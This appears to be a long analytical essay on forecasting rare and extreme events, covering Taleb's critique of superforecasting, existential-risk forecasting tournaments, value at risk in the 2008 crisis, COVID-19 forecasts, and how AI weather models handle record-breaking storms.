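Probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. Taleb takes a lognormal quantity, holds its average fixed and increases its spread, σ. With a σ of 1, the quantity has a 31 per cent chance of exceeding its average, and values above the average account for 69 per cent of its expected value. With a σ of 4, the chance falls to 2.3 per cent and their share rises to 98 per cent. If the quantity were a loss, a binary forecaster would correctly report that an above-average loss had become much less likely, even though the expected loss from such outcomes had risen.

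He also says Morgan Stanley made this mistake in 2007, when it wanted protection against a collapse in property prices but took a position that would gain from a mild fall and lose heavily from a severe one. The bank correctly predicted that prices would fall, but "collapse" did not specify how far.

### The charge of masquerade

Taleb and colleagues used this argument against forecasting tournaments in their paper on single-point forecasts, written mostly in response to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis about COVID-19. They called superforecasting a "masquerade" and said that using "sports-like" tournaments instead of extreme value theory to assess tails was "simply wrong and violates elementary probability theory".

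In the same passage, the authors concede that forecasters can estimate the probability of exceeding a threshold quite accurately, even when they cannot estimate the average. The authors complain that forecasters have chosen the one quantity that is easy to forecast, and that it is useless for managing risk.

Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that they had never tried to measure tails. IARPA had asked for better answers to the kind of question that intelligence analysts face every week. They described the two programmes as complementary with the help of signal detection theory, which compares a forecaster's hits (the share of real events that the forecaster warns of) with false alarms (the share of non-events that also bring a warning). Using rough values for skill from the tournaments, they drew two illustrative curves:

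| Hits | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasting reduces the number of false alarms needed to catch a given share of rare events. Decision-makers then choose how many false alarms to accept, depending on how much they fear a miss. Tetlock and colleagues see Taleb as urging them to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer events, which is a judgment about values and does not conflict with improving the forecasts.

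Their own figures make the two programmes look less complementary than this. People who fear ruin want to miss almost no threats, and in the bottom row the superforecasters' advantage shrinks to 90 per cent against 96. The problem is worse when real threats are rare. If 1 in 1,000 threats is real and the forecasters catch half of the real ones, about one in 320 superforecaster warnings will be right, compared with one in 620 from ordinary forecasters. That is nearly twice as often, but a government would still have to respond to hundreds of false warnings for each real one. The calculation also assumes that the superforecasters' skill carries over from ordinary questions to rare events, which nobody had tested.

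### The hidden probability

Tetlock and colleagues have a better argument, which is that people must choose which dangers to prepare for. Nobody can prepare for every disaster that someone can imagine. Taleb and colleagues accept that there are "frivolous risk claims" and limit their call for precaution to systemic risks that multiply, as epidemics do. But somebody has to decide which claims are frivolous. People have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A government that dismisses one such story and acts on another has judged their probabilities, even if it never writes down a number. Tetlock and colleagues would rather have those judgments in the open, where others can check them, than let the person with the most frightening story prevail.

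Taleb may be able to exclude some dangers from the systemic class without using probabilities, by looking at how they work. One car crash, for example, does not cause a thousand others. But this test does not rank the systemic dangers that remain. If a government can pay for either spare vaccine factories or food stocks against a nuclear winter, and a pandemic and a nuclear winter would do similar damage, the choice depends largely on which is more likely. Decision-makers therefore need at least rough probability judgments about rare events.

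It is unclear whether anyone can make such judgments well. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and say that neither side knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, likewise call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with predicting threats to humanity's existence, because feedback is slow and useful short-term indicators are hard to find.

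Tetlock and colleagues hope that ordinary questions can provide early warnings. For example, a skirmish in the South China Sea kills few people, but it may make a war between the United States and China more likely. This is plausible, but it also requires forecasting how much a skirmish raises the probability of war, and no tournament has scored forecasts of that kind.

### The 2023 rejoinder

Taleb and colleagues went too far when they replied in 2023 that being good at predicting P(K) "provides no information" on G(K). In their own formula, G(K) is proportional to P(K) as long as the shape of the tail stays the same. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president should have done if the CIA's warnings in late 2019 had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 per cent. If α was unchanged, the expected loss would also have risen tenfold, and the president could have seen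 that much more preparation was worthwhile without knowing α.

A single binary forecast doesn't determine α, the exponent of the power law, but forecasters could try to estimate it from a series of binary questions. Suppose they give a 10 per cent chance to an epidemic that kills over 1 million people and a 1 per cent chance to one that kills over 10 million. A power law through those two points has an α of 1, so the expected loss is infinite unless the calculation caps deaths at the world's population. If they instead give the larger epidemic a 0.7 per cent chance, α is 1.15, and the expected loss is about 7.5 times the lower threshold multiplied by its probability. Yet a forecaster who says 0.7 per cent when the true probability is 1 per cent worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.000009. A tournament that is adequate for testing probability forecasts could therefore fail to detect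 the error that matters most for estimating losses.

The rejoinder's new result concerns the size of event that a stated probability corresponds to. For a power law with scale L, that size is

K = L · P^(−1/α)

Halving the probability makes the corresponding event 1.8 times as large with an α of 1.15, and 3.2 times as large with an α of 0.6, which is about what Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics. Taleb and colleagues show that if the probability is itself uncertain, the average of K can be infinite even when the error in the probability is small. This happens because they allow the true probability to be arbitrarily close to zero. If forecasters were sure it lay between 0.5 and 2 per cent, K would vary by a factor of only 3.3 at an α of 1.15. The result is a good reason to distrust forecasts of vaguely defined events such as "a war", which might kill 200 people or a million. It is a weaker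 reason to distrust forecasts on tournament questions that state a threshold.

Taleb and colleagues also ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would make any practical difference. Such a small change would probably rarely matter, but the value of better forecasting depends on how wrong officials are to begin with, and many are wrong by much more than two percentage points.

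### How officials judge probabilities

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. The officials, who were attending courses at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023, estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts.

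Statements that the officials called 90 per cent likely were true only 57 or 58 per cent of the time, and those they called 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments about facts. By comparison, when volunteers in Tetlock's project said an event was 95 per cent likely, it happened about 85 per cent of the time.

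Friedman also gave some officials a two-minute explanation to read of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see it (lower is better). Even the informed group did worse than someone who always said 50 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from expressing less certainty, so the explanation did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones.

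These are quick survey responses, and Friedman warns that they measure intuition, whereas real decisions usually involve more analysis. They do answer the objection about 15 and 17 per cent, because an official who puts a probability at 90 per cent when it is nearer 60 could easily approve an operation that should not go ahead. We can learn little from them about events with a chance of 1 in 1,000. At most, they suggest that a plan should not rely on an official's judgment that something is impossible.

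### Forecasting threats to humanity

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an ambitious attempt to forecast very rare events. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how 169 superforecasters and specialists gave probabilities for threats to humanity, then spent four months trying to persuade one another. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored today, the organisers also paid participants for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what others would say.

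A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median answers for all causes together, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes those for AI:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
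|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Taleb's distinction between probability and payoff matters here too. Multiplying the experts' 20 per cent by the threshold of a tenth of humanity gives an expected loss of 2 per cent of humanity. Counting extinction at its full size raises that to at least 7.4 per cent. For the superforecasters, the same correction raises 0.9 per cent to at least 1.8. The two groups differ by a factor of about two on the probability of a catastrophe, but by a factor of about four on the expected deaths. (Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, so these are rough figures.)

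The two sides hardly changed their views in four months of argument. Karger and colleagues say that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. Participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One wrote that feedback often took more than a week, and another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex subjects.

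A smaller project brought together 22 people from the two camps for a more structured discussion of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent. This gap, a factor of more than 160, is far too wide for a government to treat either figure as a measurement.

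The choice of experts also affects the results. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction. The wording of a question can matter even more. When researchers asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute thought tournament participants would be less susceptible, which is likely, but even a hundredth of that effect would be larger than any difference between the groups in the table.

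### The first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by September 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

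Both groups underestimated the progress of AI, and superforecasters did so by more. Three of the questions concerned test scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth asked about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
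|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four questions are limited evidence, particularly as a single mistake about the speed of AI progress could explain all the errors. The pattern was reversed for green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic about technology in both fields, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

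Participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. Neither the superforecasters' record on ordinary questions nor the experts' better results on AI can settle whether the superforecasters' 1 per cent or the experts' 6 per cent is the better estimate of the risk of extinction.

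### Replaying history

History runs only once, so nobody can check whether an event that did not happen had a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. In a simulation, researchers can run the same history again. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (*ForecastBench-Sim*, 2026) paused games partway through and then played each one forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurred closely approximated its true probability. They gave 24 AI models a written report on each game and asked them for forecasts.

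Researchers asked models to forecast events in a city-building game with fires and other disasters. For 940 of the questions, the true probability was 5 per cent or less. It averaged 1.5 per cent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. None did as well as a rule that answered 5 per cent every time, though choosing that rule required knowing the range in advance. Sixteen models did beat forecasts based on the average frequency of the same events in other cities. More capable models overestimated less. The researchers ran the models with little or no extended reasoning where they could control it, so these figures may understate what the best systems can do.

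The models overestimated the probability of rare events, while events that Friedman's officials had called unlikely happened more often than they estimated. Random error alone could produce both of these seemingly contradictory results. Lee and colleagues selected events whose true probability was near zero, so there was little room to underestimate it. Friedman selected low probability judgments, some of which were low by mistake. Neither result proves that people or models generally tend to exaggerate or dismiss rare dangers.

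Taleb would also compare the simulated city to a casino's games, because fixed rules determine what can happen in it. Nothing outside those rules can occur, unlike in Taleb's real casino, where a contractor tried to dynamite the building. A model that learned to forecast the city's disasters well would have shown that it can judge small probabilities when somebody has fixed the list of possible events. That skill is useful, but forecasting in the real world is harder.

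Another experiment tests Taleb's claim that skill at binary forecasts need not carry over to payoffs. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had AI models answer yes-or-no questions about a strategy game and also give a range of values for quantities such as population and treasury. They scored the ranges by adding up Brier scores over every threshold. At the longest horizon, more capable models did better on the binary questions (a rank correlation of +0.45) and worse on the ranges (−0.42). Forecasts of COVID-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation also got worse with capability when the models saw only unlabelled numbers.

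The decline came mostly from the upper end of the ranges. More capable models were better at detecting accelerating growth and raised their high estimates accordingly, so those estimates were far too high when the growth stopped. In a forecast of Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, one model's output included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median estimates were still about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

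Models can also make the opposite error and set their high estimates too low. When Lee and colleagues tested models on the same strategy game, the true values at long horizons exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56 per cent of the time, when they should have done so at most 25 per cent of the time. A user therefore cannot fix the problem by always adjusting the tail in one direction. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring full distributions alongside binary forecasts, and Tetlock and colleagues made a similar proposal for tail risks in 2022.

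## Three tests: the 2008 crisis, COVID-19 and record-breaking weather

The models people used and the warnings they published before the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic can show whether anyone saw those disasters coming. Weather allows something closer to a controlled experiment, because researchers can leave the strongest storms out of a prediction model's training data and then check what it forecasts for a storm that strong.

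### Value at risk and the crisis of 2008

Before the crisis, large banks measured the risk of their trading positions by value at risk, a loss they expected to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of shares, and their value has a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, or $10 million. Under a bell curve, 1 per cent of days are more than 2.33 standard deviations worse than average. The bank's one-day value at risk at the 99 per cent level is therefore about $23 million, and it should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

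The figure doesn't show how much the bank will lose on those days. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a crash, earning $100,000 on 499 days out of 500 and losing $200 million on the other. The trade loses about $300,000 a day on average, but its value at risk is zero because the loss comes on fewer than 1 per cent of days. A bank that limits its traders' value at risk and pays them a share of profits gives them a reason to look for such trades. Taleb complained in 2008 that nobody had ever shown a faulty risk model to be harmless, since people who trust it may take more risk than they would without a model.

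In 2007 and 2008 value at risk failed even by its own standard. A bank's trading losses should exceed its 99 per cent value at risk on about 1 day in 100. UBS, a Swiss bank, reported 29 such days in 2007 and 50 in 2008, and Deutsche Bank reported 12 and 35. If a bank's model is right and the days are independent, the chance of 12 or more such days in a year is less than 1 in 50,000.

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a bell curve, a fall that large would happen about once every 10¹³⁵ years. Under a fat-tailed distribution with a tail index of 3 and the same standard deviation, it would happen about once every 290 years, which still cannot explain several in a row. Most likely, the standard deviation was estimated from a calmer period and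 was far too small. If the true standard deviation had risen tenfold, these were moves of 2.5 standard deviations.

The banks' excess losses may have had the same cause. If the standard deviation of a bank's daily results triples and the bank does not update its model, its losses will exceed its value at risk on about 55 days a year, even if the results still follow a bell curve. The counts are therefore better evidence of a change in the markets than of fat tails.

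UBS lost heavily on positions that hardly appeared in its value at risk. In a report to shareholders in April 2008, the bank explained that it had bought protection on only 2 to 4 per cent of the value of some mortgage securities. Past prices suggested that this was enough, so it treated the positions as fully hedged. But the price history its analysts used did not include a nationwide fall in US house prices. The analysts did know that mortgage securities could lose value, whereas the managers of Taleb's casino had no variable for the tiger.

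Taleb warned in 2006 about Fannie Mae, a company that bought and guaranteed American mortgages with the government's implied backing. He wrote that it seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite, vulnerable to the slightest hiccup", although its large staff of scientists considered such events unlikely. The government took control of the company in September 2008.

Taleb gave no date or probability, and he didn't need to. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to study the causes of the crisis, reported that Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac together owned or guaranteed about $75 of loans for every dollar of capital at the end of 2007. At that ratio, a loss of about 1.3 per cent on the loans would use up all the capital. Anyone could work this out from the companies' accounts without knowing how likely the loss was. But as with Sornette's successes, we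 can learn little about the method from one correct warning unless we also know how many of the other institutions Taleb considered fragile later failed.

Others forecast the fall in house prices itself, by comparing prices with what normally limits them. The economist Dean Baker argued in 2002 that American house prices had risen much faster than rents, and Robert Shiller argued in 2005 that they had departed from their pattern over the previous century. Also in 2005, Sornette and Zhou used their bubble formula to predict a peak in mid-2006. Baker was right about the direction but four years early, a long wait for anyone betting on a fall.

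To forecast a banking crisis, one had to know not only that house prices would fall but also who would bear the losses and how much they had borrowed. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, came closest to doing so in August 2005, when he told a meeting of central bankers that pay in finance rewarded people for taking hidden tail risks, and that banks might stop lending to one another in a crisis.

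These warnings contradicted a respectable theory that the danger had fallen. In 2004 Ben Bernanke, who later ran the Federal Reserve, described a "great moderation" in which the economy had become steadily more stable, and he had data and several plausible explanations to support this. Taleb compares him to the turkey. The comparison is fair in one respect, since Bernanke's data could not show what a nationwide fall in house prices would do to heavily indebted banks. But unlike the turkey, he could have consulted people who were worried about that. The crisis was a black swan for many bankers but a grey one for anyone who put the separate warnings together, although nobody had a reliable estimate of its date or size.

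### The pandemic and the argument over waiting

On 26 January 2020 Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taleb published a short note, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. At the time, the World Health Organization knew of about 2,000 cases of the new coronavirus, nearly all in China. The note argued that a disease can spread further in a well-connected world than past outbreaks suggest, that early estimates of its spread are probably too low, and that governments should therefore restrict travel immediately, while doing so was still cheap. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

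The note did not forecast a number of deaths. Its argument rests on how contagion works, and Taleb and colleagues gave a mathematical version of it that July. If cases grow at an average rate r for a time t, then

X = X₀ · e^(rt)

where X₀ is the number of cases at the start. A small error in r becomes a large error in X. Suppose that cases may double every three days or every four, and that both are equally likely. After 60 days, one case has become about 1,050,000 or about 33,000. The average of the two is about 541,000, but someone who calculates with the average growth rate will forecast only 185,000. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the number of cases to expect.

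It can also produce a fat tail. If r follows an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, so that P(r > s) = e^(−λs), then for a single initial case

P(X > x) = P(r > ln x / t) = x^(−λ/t)

This is a power law with a tail index of λ/t, so the tail gets fatter the longer growth continues. Real growth rates have an upper limit, and growth stops when people change their behaviour or become immune, so the power law cannot hold indefinitely. But the calculation shows why someone who knows only roughly how fast a disease spreads can have almost no idea how many people it will infect.

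The epidemiologist John Ioannidis took the opposite view in an essay on 17 March 2020, complaining that "we are making decisions without reliable data". His illustration assumed that 1 per cent of Americans would catch the virus and that 0.3 per cent of those would die, which gives about 10,000 deaths. About 350,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2020 alone. Most of his error came from the assumed 1 per cent, which depends on how the disease multiplies. He also gave a pessimistic scenario of 40 million deaths worldwide, which he did not endorse.

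Taleb and colleagues call the advice to wait a "delay fallacy" because, they argue, it is often too late to act by the time an extreme event arrives. They think doubt strengthens the case for precaution, as it does with a glass of water that might be poisoned. For systemic threats that multiply, they therefore want evidence of no harm before relaxing precautions.

This is persuasive for travel restrictions in January, which governments could have lifted within weeks if the disease had turned out to be mild. It is less persuasive for closing schools for months, because that also does harm, and better data on who was at risk could have changed the right decision. Ioannidis was writing about measures like school closures, so to some extent the two sides were arguing about different decisions. But Italy had already recorded more than 2,000 deaths when his essay appeared, and waiting for better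 data also carried risks.

They also disagreed about how to compare risks. Ioannidis and colleagues calculated that in many badly affected places, the average daily risk of death for someone under 65 was similar to that of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues replied, as Cirillo and Taleb had, that car accidents, unlike infections, cannot multiply. The comparison may help one person decide whether to go to the shops, but it will mislead a government, because preventing one infection may also prevent many later ones.

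Ioannidis and two co-authors later argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed, and many forecasts had been wrong. In March 2020, for example, the governor of New York warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but the number of patients peaked at under 19,000. Taleb and his colleagues answer that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong, because people should not use single numbers to judge how well a fat-tailed process is understood. They add that a frightening forecast can prevent what it predicts by changing people's behaviour. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, an adviser to the American government, said that infections could reach 100,000 a day, and confirmed infections passed that level in November. Taleb and his colleagues read his statement as a warning about what would happen if nobody acted.

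It is reasonable to read forecasts as warnings, but doing so would excuse any alarm that did not come true. A better approach is to state what will happen with and without a given measure, and compare places that adopted it with places that did not. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2020. Its response shows that an early warning was usable, although an island can control its borders more easily than most countries.

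Taleb insisted that the pandemic was a white swan. He had written in *The Black Swan* of the risk of "a very strange acute virus spreading throughout the planet", and in October 2019 a planning exercise at Johns Hopkins University had simulated a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. Tetlock and colleagues prefer to call the pandemic "grayish". Both descriptions can be right, because whether another pandemic would come was a different question from when. Almost every epidemiologist expected one sooner or later. But there had been four influenza pandemics in roughly a century, so in late 2019 a sensible forecaster might have put the chance of one starting in the next year at around 4 per cent, and the chance of one that would kill millions lower. Governments could keep masks in stock without knowing the date, but most of them failed in such preparations and in the weeks after the January warnings.

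### Hiding the strongest storms from a model

AI weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They usually use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Most AI models contain no physics equations. They learn how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next, typically over six hours, and make longer forecasts by repeatedly applying the same step to their own output.

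Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how an AI weather model handles a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all those in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step intensity scale, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version after removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

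One of the test storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour within a day in 2023. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the full model and the comparison version reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. The model trained without strong cyclones forecast a moderate Category 3 storm. When the researchers started it from cyclones already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that they would weaken. The comparison version was trained on just as little data, so the missing storms caused the failure.

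A user would have had no sign that anything was wrong, because the model did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones. Its record, like the turkey's, was excellent on everything except the event that mattered.

The model did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from its training data. A version trained without those in the western Pacific still forecast that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to Category 5 pressures, and it matched the full model on 3 of 13 storms. A version trained without strong Atlantic cyclones had similar success in the Atlantic. The model had evidently learned from similar storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though some had equally low pressure. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones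 draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

Even the full model had not learned the physics. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the forces that push it outwards. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the full model and the model trained without strong cyclones violated this balance to about the same degree. The full model was better because its training data included comparable storms, not because it had learned a law that covers all of them. Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of event, but they expect other models to fail in the same way because those models learn by the same method.

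A storm in April 2024 provided a natural version of the test. It brought an average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast 55 millimetres five days ahead, while FuXi, a Chinese model, forecast less than 33. The paper attributes GraphCast's success to "translocation", or learning from similar storms in other regions. The training data contained many such storms with as much rain or more, and GraphCast's calculations for Dubai drew on data from much of the Northern Hemisphere.

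The Dubai storm was a grey swan for the city but not for the hemisphere, and GraphCast may have learned from similar storms elsewhere. The researchers lacked the resources to retrain it without those storms, so this explanation is less secure than the cyclone result. But GraphCast did poorly on the hemisphere's heaviest rainstorms of the same kind, which had few equals in its training data, as one would expect if it had learned from similar storms instead of extrapolating from weaker ones.

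### Broken records, and a dispute about how to count them

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model on a much larger set of events. They counted a temperature or wind speed in 2020 as a record if it went beyond the extreme for the same place and calendar month in 1979 to 2017. Because each grid cell counts separately, one heatwave can produce thousands of records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

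The AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model was better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record. Judging forecasts only on days when records were broken can reward a model that predicts extremes too often. To check for this, the researchers also selected cases in which the models had forecast a record, and the physics-based model still did better.

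In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. It used AI models that each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which leads a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of 38 °C and a 20 per cent chance of 43 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 39 °C, so even a model that captures the odds perfectly will never forecast a record. A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible outcome, so it will sometimes reach 43 °C.

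Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. At three days ahead, Brier scores for record heat were 24 per cent better for WeatherNext 2 and 21 per cent better for WeatherGen than for the physics-based ensemble. Records happened about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, and almost exactly as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

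These results depend partly on which data are treated as the truth. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and the two have only 317,268 in common. Judged against ERA5, the AI ensembles were better on some measures and worse on others. Judged against 5,778 weather stations, they were ahead again but by less, and about half of the record temperatures were still hotter than every AI forecast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9 and 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often.

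The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wessel and colleagues show that an AI ensemble can estimate the probability of record heat better than the physics-based ensemble of 2022, but they say this does not rule out a weakness in extrapolation. Record heat is an easier case because a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Madrid, so applying patterns learned in one place to another (translocation) may be enough. A cyclone stronger than any on Earth since 1979 has no comparable example elsewhere in that period.

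In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 published studies in November and found that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. But almost all the tests on records had used AI models that give a single forecast, so the finding is open to Wessel's objection. The review also describes a cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature at one place fell 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, the AI models predicted the front's arrival better than the physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the sudden drop. Their advantage may have come from having learned how fast such fronts usually travel, which would not help them predict whatever was unusual about this one.

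Cyclone forecasts show a similar split between position and strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10 per cent. Part of this weakness may come from ERA5, which understates the winds in cyclones. Better forecasts of position can save lives by helping people decide when to leave, but city officials also need accurate forecasts of wind strength to judge whether buildings will stand.

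Researchers can also combine the two kinds of model. In one study that Messori and colleagues describe, an AI model supplied the large-scale weather and a physics-based model calculated the local rain. The combination extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain in the North China floods of July 2023 from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

### Making storms that nobody has seen

A forecast covers the next few days, while engineers and insurers want to know what the worst storm of the next century could look like. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, make such storms by altering real ones. Their model was Hurricane Sandy, which in 2012 turned sharply west and struck the American coast near New York, something no other recorded hurricane had done in the same way. They took Hurricane Fiona, which in 2022 passed well out to sea on its way to Canada, and searched for a small change in the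 weather two days earlier that would have produced another Sandy. The search minimises a penalty:

J = (x − g)² + a · D + b · N

Here x is the depth of the storm at a chosen point near the coast, and g is the target depth. D is the average squared change to the starting weather, so a large weight a keeps the start close to the real weather. N penalises abrupt changes in the first hour, a sign of an unphysical start. The computer runs the forecast, calculates which adjustments to the starting weather would reduce J, makes them and repeats this 1,000 times. The forecasting model combines equations of physics with learned corrections.

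The altered Fiona turned west and reached a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, well below Sandy's 940. Finer versions of the model gave a slightly weaker storm, at 927 and 929. Four other hurricanes produced similar results. The decisive change was mostly outside the hurricane, in a trough of low pressure in the jet stream that merged with it. An emergency planner can use this to see how an ordinary hurricane could become a disaster and what to watch for.

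The storm is a grey swan that we can describe in some detail, but the method does not show how likely such a storm is. When Hakim and Agrawal changed Fiona's starting weather at random 1,000 times, no forecast came close to the storm they had made, and the trough it needed was about as cold as any on record for the date. Their model is also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

*Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* describes a way to estimate probabilities as well. An AI model identifies which runs of a physics-based model seem to be heading towards an extreme, so that computing time can be used for those runs. The resulting estimates of how often extremes occur closely match those from much longer simulations. Retraining an AI model on a few of these simulated extremes can also be enough to make it forecast such events accurately, which would partly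 fix the weakness found in the cyclone experiment.

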